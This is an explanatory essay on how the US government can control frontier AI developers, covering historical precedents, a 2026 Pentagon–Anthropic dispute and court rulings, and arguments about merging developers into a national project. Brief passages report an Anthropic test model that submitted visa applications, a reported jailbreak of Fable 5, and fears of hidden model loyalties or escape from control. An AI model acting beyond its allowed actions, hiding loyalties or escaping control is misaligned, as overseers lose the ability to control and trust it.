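Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, under a 1916 law that let the president do so in wartime. Three months later, Congress passed a law that guaranteed the owners their average income from the three years before the takeover and required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The official in charge asked for five more years, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the railways on 1 March 1920, after 26 months of government control that cost the Treasury roughly a billion dollars.

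The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set no time limit on government control. It made the federal government the sole owner of the material for nuclear weapons, abolished private patents on the weapons, and made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it. Congress allowed private reactors under licence in 1954 and private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964, but the government has always kept control of the weapons. The government had built the bomb itself, so there was no private owner to return the technology to.

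In September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion and demanded 79.9 per cent of the company in return. Congress had not voted on the rescue. The Treasury sold the last of its shares in December 2012, and the government as a whole made a profit of about $23 billion. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because they would have lost everything if AIG had gone bankrupt. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017, finding that the shareholders were not entitled to bring the case.

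The rescue of General Motors shows how broadly a president can use money that Congress approved for another purpose. After the Senate blocked a rescue of the car makers in December 2008, George W. Bush lent them money from a fund for financial institutions. The following March, when the government was still only a lender, Barack Obama's officials made General Motors' chief executive resign. The Treasury received about 61 per cent of the reorganised company in July 2009. It sold its last shares in December 2013, having lost more than $10 billion on the rescue.

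Both companies needed rescuing, but a developer with a year's lead would not. The government also wanted its money back, which gave it a reason to sell its shares. It might have no such reason to give up control of an AI developer, and even if it sold its shares, it would still have any copies of the model's weights it had made.

### The argument that the state does not need ownership

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that the US government can get most of what it wants from AI companies without owning them. They expected officials to tighten control step by step, a prediction The Cairo Review also made in 2026. The steps they list include placing permanent government staff inside companies, requiring approval for large training runs, limiting researchers' travel, and holding shares that carry a veto over major decisions.

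They gave several reasons why full nationalisation was unlikely. Officials would fear losing the country's technical lead if competition ended. The largest developers are parts of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose owners would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. And the government wants control over only some matters, such as weapons, cyberattacks and sales to China, and can get that control more cheaply through rules and contracts. They did not rule out government ownership. In one of their scenarios, the government buys a small biotechnology company because its AI makes it easy to design deadly viruses.

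One objection to the view that cost and law would prevent nationalisation is that it treats AI like an ordinary industry. A government that believed a company was about to build something as decisive as the atomic bomb might find the money and the legal authority, as Congress did after 1945. Another objection is to calling measures such as reporting duties and contracts nationalisation. These measures are normal in regulated industries, so the label makes it hard to tell when the state has really taken over.

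The paper's conclusion fits the law well, since nearly every existing legal power stops short of ownership. But many of the steps it lists, including travel limits and compulsory approval of training runs, would probably need new statutes. The paper also assumes a government that acts to protect national security, but the same gradual method would suit a president who wanted power for himself.

### What a president can do without Congress

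The table sorts the means by who has to act now, without a new statute.

| Means | Who has to act | Time to take effect | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting demands | President, while the Defense Production Act is in force | Weeks to months | See it |
| Contract terms | An agency and the company | Weeks to months | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Invention secrecy | A defence agency and the patent office | Months, after a patent application | Restrict disclosure of methods |
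| Export controls | Commerce Department | One day | Restrict its release |
| Supply-chain designation | Defense secretary | Days | None directly |
| Compulsory orders | President, while the Defense Production Act is in force | Up to three weeks | Use it first, and perhaps change it |
| Emergency economic powers | President | One day | Restrict or stop foreign dealings |
| Shares | An agency with money from Congress, and the company | Months | Votes, and perhaps a veto |
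| Seizure with compensation | Congress, in almost every case | Months or more | All four powers |

A president acting alone could obstruct a company more easily than he could take control of its model, but he could use obstruction to gain control. In one week he could restrict a developer's exports, exclude it from military work and send it a compulsory order of doubtful legality, then offer to withdraw all three if it signed a contract giving the government its own copy of the model's weights. If the company signed, the government would get the weights without a court ruling on the order or a vote in Congress on the transfer.

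Congress would struggle to undo this. It can end a national emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so opponents would usually need two thirds of both houses. War on the Rocks points out that Congress cannot itself legally force a president to obey a statute, and has to rely on funding, oversight and impeachment. The Defense Production Act gives Congress more leverage. Most of the Act's powers expire unless both houses vote to renew them, so a majority in either house could refuse until the president accepted limits on their use against AI developers.

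## How the US government used its leverage over AI companies in 2026

In the last week of February 2026, the Trump administration tried to make Anthropic give up two limits on how the military could use its AI. It threatened Anthropic with a compulsory order, told every federal agency to stop using the company's models, and barred military contractors from dealing with it, all steps a president can take without Congress.

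### The contract and the two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the history of the relationship, most of it undisputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security work. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

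Anthropic's terms of use for the government were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

In the autumn of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted that Claude be available to it and its contractors for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Throughout the winter, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering,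 exchanged draft wording by email.

Amodei explained the refusals in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. On surveillance, he said an agency could legally buy data that private firms had collected about Americans and have AI analyse all of it, which "was just never useful before the era of AI". He objected to weapons that fire without any human involvement, partly because he considered today's models too unreliable to choose targets. He also asked who would be accountable for an army of ten million drones controlled by one person or a small group, and wanted a public discussion of "who is holding the button and who can say no".

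He did not rule out such weapons permanently, because the country's adversaries might build them. Anthropic had offered to help develop prototypes in a sealed test environment, but Amodei said the Pentagon was interested only if it could do whatever it wanted with them from the start.

He estimated that the two exceptions covered one or two per cent of what the military wanted to do, and he knew of no one in the field who had run into them. If he was right, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting the limits, but the limits had not yet protected anyone.

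### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as vital.

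In the following three days, the Pentagon sent wording in which it seemed to accept the two limits. Amodei told CBS News that the wording also included phrases such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate", which undid the concession. On 26 February he said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Donald Trump accused Anthropic on social media of trying to make the military obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution", and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate procurement laws. His department's chief information officer gave the military 180 days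 to remove the company's products, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum, which Michael wrote after the government had already taken two of the three measures that Anthropic challenged in California. Officials later conceded that they had made procedural errors. Immediately after the ban, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here".

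Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to rule on such an order.

### What OpenAI signed

Hours after Trump's post, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But the wording OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" and tied the limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, both of which the government can change. After heavy criticism, OpenAI renegotiated within days, and the Pentagon accepted a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it had bought. Altman admitted he should not have rushed the deal.

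The new clause addressed the practice Amodei had described to CBS News, so the Pentagon gave OpenAI part of what it had just punished Anthropic for requesting. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's clause easier to accept, because much depends on what counts as intentional and on how government lawyers read the law. Or officials may have minded the limits less than they minded a company insisting on them in public. Lin's ruling supports the second explanation, because she found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

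The Pentagon had a replacement within a day. When several developers have models of similar quality, one company's refusal causes the government some delay and inconvenience but does not stop it from doing what it wants.

### Who should have the last word

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, rather than suppliers, should set military policy. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, and courts check whether they have stayed within the law. If a supplier can add its own rules, a private person whom no voter chose, such as Amodei, makes part of that policy, and the next supplier's rules may be much worse than Anthropic's. The CBS interviewer made a similar point to Amodei when she said that Boeing does not tell the military how to use its aircraft.

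Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander cannot easily plan around software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. The appeals court that later heard part of the case took this worry seriously. It noted that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas mission, causing "alarm" at the Pentagon, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. Anthropic said in February that it had never objected to particular operations.

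Michael made a broader complaint on CNBC on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so the weapons makers that supply the Pentagon could not use Claude for their work. But according to the court record, Anthropic had offered to drop everything except its two limits. He may have been describing the terms for ordinary customers.

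Amodei's best argument is that a private company may decide what it sells. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from someone else, and he said he would have respected that decision. The freedom to decline matters most for tools of repression, because the law may not yet forbid the ways a leader wants to misuse AI. If every developer had to supply anything legal, no company could refuse to help such a leader before Congress changed the law. Amodei told CBS News that a quarrel between a company and the Pentagon was no long-term solution and that Congress should set the limits.

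These two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests, because a company that refuses to sell is not commanding the army, and a government can change suppliers without punishing the old one. Lin likewise wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, but found the wider measures against Anthropic illegal.

That solution depends on having other suppliers. If Anthropic had been a year ahead, switching to another contractor would have worked much less well, because no other contractor could have supplied what the military lost. Amodei said officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months or longer. He had an interest in saying so, but a government that believed this would have had more reason to force the company to cooperate than to drop it as a supplier.

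### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because designations under the two laws Hegseth had used are challenged in different courts. Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

| Question | Judge Lin in California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
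| What counts as a supply-chain risk? | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, even without bad intent |
| Did officials retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, they acted because contract talks had failed |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | The urgency of the situation excused the lack of one |
| What happened to the designation? | It fell | It remains in force |

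The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". The 2018 Act covers the risk that a person may sabotage a product, add harmful functions to it, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes malicious acts. The majority disagreed and held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model not to do certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

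The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) suggests that, under this reading, a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills might be a supply-chain risk, and so might a logistics firm that will not send staff into a war zone without protection. The reading could also cover every leading AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government had already conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. If the reading stands, a defense secretary could choose which developer to blacklist.

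The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of a hearing partly because the war with Iran began within days of the ban. Lin had found that the government showed no urgency to justify acting before Anthropic could respond. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had told the court that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used the company's models in the war after the talks collapsed.

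On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to take this one because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December the court had announced no decision.

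Anthropic says the ban has lost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering ever, and its shares closed the first day 17 per cent above the offer price, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Michael said the next day that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or for its supply chain.

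A rich developer with millions of private customers could therefore refuse the government and survive, but a company that depended on defence contracts probably could not. The Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms, and it lost the use of a model that Hegseth had praised. But it did penalize Anthropic heavily for refusing, and every other developer could see that.

### Voluntary access and the Fable 5 restriction

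Three months after the ban, the White House prepared rules for government access to new models before their release. It withdrew a draft executive order in late May and issued a slightly modified version in June. The Cairo Review reports that the order rejects any system of licences or advance approval. Instead, developers may voluntarily give the government access for 30 days before release. Officials test the model against classified benchmarks, and confidentiality rules protect what they learn.

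The process may be less voluntary than the order suggests. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives, who had just watched the government blacklist a competitor, now believe it expects early access and constant consultation about major launches. Even the existing tests were politically delicate. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in submitting models for voluntary evaluation, then soon took it down.

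The same month, the government intervened after Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June as the public version of Mythos 5, a more restricted model. According to press reports, Amazon Web Services told American officials about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting the model to ignore its safeguards. The government then directed Anthropic to restrict access. Anthropic said officials "believed" they knew of such a method but had given no evidence or details. The company accepted there was a problem but considered it too limited to justify broad restrictions.

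The warning deserved attention because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and earns money from hosting its models, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate. If someone had found a way to use such a model for cyberattacks, a quick halt was sensible. But outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was real, since the details remain classified or disputed. The Cairo Review says there may have been secret evidence that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos's abilities, but that this was probably not the main reason for the halt.

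It is equally unclear who made the decision. The episode probably involved the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department as well as the White House, and The Cairo Review concludes that officials and companies improvised the process. The restriction applied to foreign users, so it looked like an export control. That would make it lawful on its face, but nobody publicly settled which agency may delay or withdraw a model, what it must prove, or how the company can appeal. The restriction ended before the summer was over.

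Anthropic disagreed but complied this time. In February it could explain its position publicly and ask a judge to compare the government's reasons with its actions. In June the government kept its reasons secret and said that Anthropic's product was unsafe. That is much harder for a company to contest while customers are waiting. An official who wanted to hurt a developer would find the June method more effective, and might use it even when no safety problem existed. There is no evidence that this happened with Fable 5.

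### A share in the companies

Trump also became interested in the government owning part of the industry. In early June he suggested that AI companies might give the United States stakes that "could be given to the American public". On 10 June he said he would soon invite "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back. Three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, which would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The same stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September.

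Officials could point to the government's stake in Intel, which had given it little say over the company. US Steel is a more worrying precedent. In June 2025, in return for approving US Steel's sale to a Japanese company, the government received a single "golden share" that has almost no financial value but lets the president veto plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad. A golden share in an AI developer would matter far more than 5 per cent of the profits if it carried a veto over releases or customers.

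Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a small public stake like the one OpenAI offered could let citizens share in the gains from AI and give the companies some of the legitimacy they lack. He also calls it "political insurance", because giving up a few per cent may cost a company less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. Techdirt regards the idea as a demand for payment, in which Trump takes a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. In both accounts, the company expects the government to treat it more gently after the deal.

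Kalash warns that a government that owns part of a developer will lose money if it investigates the company or makes it pay for harm it has caused. He would put any stake in a separate public fund, keep it away from the ministries that buy or regulate AI, and cap or suspend its voting rights. He would also rule out special treatment for the company in antitrust cases, safety rules and government purchasing. The public discussion of government stakes began instead with remarks by the president and a private offer from one company.

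A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raises the possibility of going further. It refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate policy. The draft has no legal force, but Anthropic's experience shows that the administration could put pressure on a company without a new law.

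### The accord and the task forces

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised to build strong internal controls that track what their models can do, set up teams to run those controls, work with independent auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. None of the promises concerns what the government may do with the companies' models.

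On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

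The force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the meeting, members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules. That week the leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

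Michael is to build the system through which companies warn the government of security breaches and jailbreaks. Such a system could have helped with Fable 5 by giving officials a regular way to hear about the problem from the company. But Anthropic would have to report its failures to Michael, who wrote the case for blacklisting it and was still calling it a risk on television five weeks after the charter. That gives the company a reason to report as little as it can. Officials would probably learn more if the system were run by someone who had no part in such disputes.

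The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review lists six functions for the task force, including organising criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommending which cases to prioritise, writing guidance for prosecutors, and serving as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle a case. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval for these steps.

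Large departments commonly coordinate this way, and it may prevent two offices from pursuing the same company over the same facts. But it also gives senior political appointees early notice of investigations into AI companies and direct contact with a body that answers to the president. Appointees could use that knowledge to protect a cooperative developer or to encourage a case against one that had refused an order. No public evidence shows that either has happened.

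On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House statement set the following dates.

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for checking that models do not enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
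- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The accord was the most orderly procedure of the year, with named participants and public deadlines. It is weak because each company hires its own auditor and has its own directors judge the result. The statement announced no penalty for missing a deadline. The government can still punish a company that ignores the accord, but only through the other means it used in 2026, which leave it considerable discretion.

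### What the new Congress can change

The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from 3 January 2027, four weeks before the accord's January deadline and less than six weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's time runs out. Their committee chairs will be able to summon Hegseth, Michael and Clayton and demand the documents behind the Fable 5 restriction. They could learn which official made the decision and under what law, which neither Anthropic nor the public could find out in June. Officials can resist a subpoena for months, and classified evidence may be withheld from the public, but members of the intelligence committees can usually see it.

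Democrats can also attach conditions to the money for the Pentagon's AI contracts, and to any renewal of the Defense Production Act that comes before them. Passing a new law on their own will be harder, because Trump can veto it and a bill normally needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Bills that have not passed by 3 January must be reintroduced. That deadline applies to a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which The Vanguard USA mentions, and to any bill based on Blackburn's draft.

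The yearly defence authorisation act is Congress's best opportunity to set such limits, because both parties want it to pass and presidents rarely veto it. Congress could use it to forbid the military from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, whoever supplies the model. Anthropic could impose that limit only on its own product, and the Pentagon found another supplier in less than a day.

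## The possible arrangements, from private ownership to a single state project

At the end of 2026, the United States had several frontier developers within weeks or months of each other. They were subject to ordinary law and could show new models to the government through a voluntary process. Nobody designed this arrangement, and it would end if one company pulled a year ahead. Officials could then leave the leader alone, help its rivals catch up, require it to hold a license, or merge it with other developers under public control.

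### Six arrangements

If the government did nothing new, the leading company would hold almost all the power over its model. Its chief executive would decide what the model worked on and who could buy it, and outsiders would see only what the company chose to show them. Officials could still obstruct the company, as they did with Fable 5, and a court could order it to hand over documents.

A government that wanted competition could try to keep several companies close together. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests two rules that would help. The leader would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as the best available. It would also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. (Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips.)

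If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, rivals could always buy the equivalent of the leader's model from a year earlier, so the rule would cap the lead at about a year. A ratio of three instead of ten would cap it at just under six months. The rule would still work if research sped up, because it limits the gap in capability rather than the gap in time. However, more companies would hold powerful weights, so a thief would have more places to steal them from.

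Under a licensing regulator, companies would keep their models but need permission to train and release them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system could develop from simple reporting duties. At first, a company would notify the regulator before any training run above a certain amount of computing power. Later it would also have to submit a written case that the run was safe, and eventually it would need approval for both training and release. Auditors could look for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with undeclared work might not answer in time. A company that refused to take part would not get the chips it needed.

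OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes making CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, the main federal body for frontier safety. Such a body needs someone to check its work. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the same authority set the standards for frontier models and verify that models meet them. A regulator could not give a model orders, but the power to withhold licences would give officials another way to extract favours.

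In a public-private consortium, the government would coordinate two or more companies, which would keep their staff and shareholders. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* takes its name from the 2020 programme in which the federal government paid several drug companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines at the same time. Those companies stayed separate, and the government bought the vaccines. A closer consortium would pool the companies' chips and train one model. If its contract required both the government and the companies to approve each new use of the model, either side could block the other. If the contract gave the government the final say, the consortium would effectively be a national project.

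A single national project would merge all frontier AI development in the country under a director who answered to the president. Congress could cut off its funding, and members with security clearance could ask questions, but the president would hold all four powers.

A joint international laboratory would give those powers to a council of governments. An international inspectorate, which Altman prefers, would instead examine models that others build, and could exist alongside any of the other arrangements. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) studies how desirable a joint project would be and what its best feasible version would look like, though Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are. One difficulty with a joint laboratory is that the host country could send in soldiers despite the treaty.

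| Arrangement | Who can see the model | Who can give it orders | Who can release it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company under ordinary law | The company and anyone it admits | Its chief executive | The company, within export rules | The company, or the government by obstruction |
| Several companies close together | Each company its own; rivals can test what others sell | Each chief executive, for one company's model | Each company, under pressure to sell | Each company its own; only the government could stop them all |
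| Companies under a licensing regulator | The companies and the regulator | Each chief executive | The company, with the regulator's permission | The company or the regulator |
| Public-private consortium | The member companies and the government | Whoever the contract names | The partners together | The government, or a partner that runs the machines |
| Single national project | The president, project staff and some members of Congress | The president | The president | The president, or Congress by cutting off money |
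| Joint international laboratory | The member governments | A council of those governments | The council | The council, or the host country by force |

As long as the companies stay separate and private, a president who wants to use a frontier model against citizens needs at least one company to cooperate. In a national project, the president would need only the director's cooperation, and could replace a director who refused.

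### What merging the companies would change

Close rivalry leaves less time for safety work because a company can delay its model only as long as its lead lasts. In November 2026 OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 within ten days. If Anthropic had spent another month testing the model before release, OpenAI would have set the record first. A company a year ahead could test for six months and still be six months ahead, and a merged project would have no domestic rival.

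Forethought doubts that merging the companies into one project would gain much time. Teams inside one project may race each other, and a government can also slow separate companies by law. If every company has to run the same tests before release, none falls behind by running them. Rivalry also produces some safety work, since companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish research to appear more responsible.

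Pooling American chips in a single project might lengthen the US lead over China, which would give the project more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A large project might also be slower and less inventive than several small ones. And politicians who had justified the project to voters as a race against China would find it hard to pause, even when a pause was most needed.

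Security initially seems like the best reason to merge AI projects. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's own experts. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, whose top two levels protect against determined states. In 2024, he wrote, no company had reached even the third level. Reaching the top of the scale would require companies to vet employees' finances and families, restrict their travel, and make them work in windowless rooms without phones. Companies are unlikely to do this unless the government makes their competitors do it too.

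But the government could impose those rules on several companies without merging them. Forethought points out that a single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder, and perhaps sooner, to steal from it. The Manhattan Project had wartime secrecy and the full backing of the state, yet Klaus Fuchs and others passed its designs to the Soviet Union. Forethought expects merging to make theft harder for most thieves, but perhaps not for China, which has the means to keep trying.

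The main argument against merging is that it would concentrate power. A merged project would have more resources than any company has now, and nobody outside it could build anything comparable. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay much more attention to one project than to five.

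Merging would also eliminate the rivals best able to catch wrongdoing. If a developer gave its model a secret loyalty, engineers at a rival company would know how to look for it, could compare the model with their own, and would profit from exposing it. In a merged project, those engineers would all work for the same employer, and anyone who raised the alarm would be accusing it, perhaps by revealing classified information. Forethought accepts that a well-designed project could let private companies adapt and sell its models. But the project's leaders could later reverse that policy, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell their models to survive.

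Competition between companies does less to protect the public from the government. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Anthropic with OpenAI within hours. Still, a president who wanted to use every frontier model would have to persuade or coerce several companies, and some of them might make the pressure public.

In China, competition between companies does little to restrain the state. The country's leading AI developers are mostly private and compete hard, but the party-state can steer all of them through the registration, procurement and informal guidance that The Cairo Review describes. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, which lets officials examine the model and influence its release. The state can also gain influence inside a company through a small shareholding. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of an important subsidiary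 of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A 2017 law requires all organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese company that refused an order could not count on an independent court or an opposition party to defend it. Private ownership restrains an American president only while companies can count on those institutions, as Anthropic could when it sued.

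Some people favour merging soon because they expect training to become too expensive for more than one project anyway. Forethought replies that rising costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. Suppose training a model costs $100 billion and AI brings in $250 billion altogether. Two projects that split the revenue evenly would each take in $125 billion and still make a profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

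Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It holds this view weakly, but says no one should be very confident that merging would be good. It thinks how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. That makes the contract, the regulator's powers and the rules of access more urgent for an official than whether to merge.

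Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject both a US national project and lightly regulated private development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI far beyond human ability, if built soon, to escape control and probably cause human extinction. They rate a national project as high risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but low risk for misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors. They rate lightly regulated private development as high risk for loss of control and such misuse, and medium risk for war and authoritarian rule. They want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide. Their ratings are judgements, but even people who doubt the extinction argument can accept that a national project keeps AI from terrorists at the risk of putting it within reach of a would-be dictator.

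### The arguments over public ownership

Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership because he thinks the AI companies threaten popular sovereignty. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter Forever Wars, he argued that only the state has power comparable to that of the billionaires who control AI. Many readers took his later column, from autumn 2026, for a bailout plan, and one told him that France had paid owners heavily for its nationalisations in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

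The law is against him on both points, since the Act no longer allows seizure and the Constitution requires compensation. More seriously, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and complains that its makers are embedding themselves in the security state, yet seizure would give AI to that same state, whoever was president. He shows why a company should not have this power, but he would need to explain what would restrain the government once it had it.

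In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and face free competitors that are only slightly behind. They propose that if investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run their data centres like public water or electricity utilities. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, the models could be open and free of advertising, and the laboratories could stop pursuing AGI. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

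The advantage of this plan is that a bankrupt company would be willing to sell, because it has little to lose. But the plan hardly applies to a company with a year's lead, which would be the last to run out of money. Anthropic's record share sale came three months after the article appeared. Civil-service pay would also drive away many of the people who make the laboratories valuable. In addition, a president can appoint and dismiss the heads of most federal agencies.

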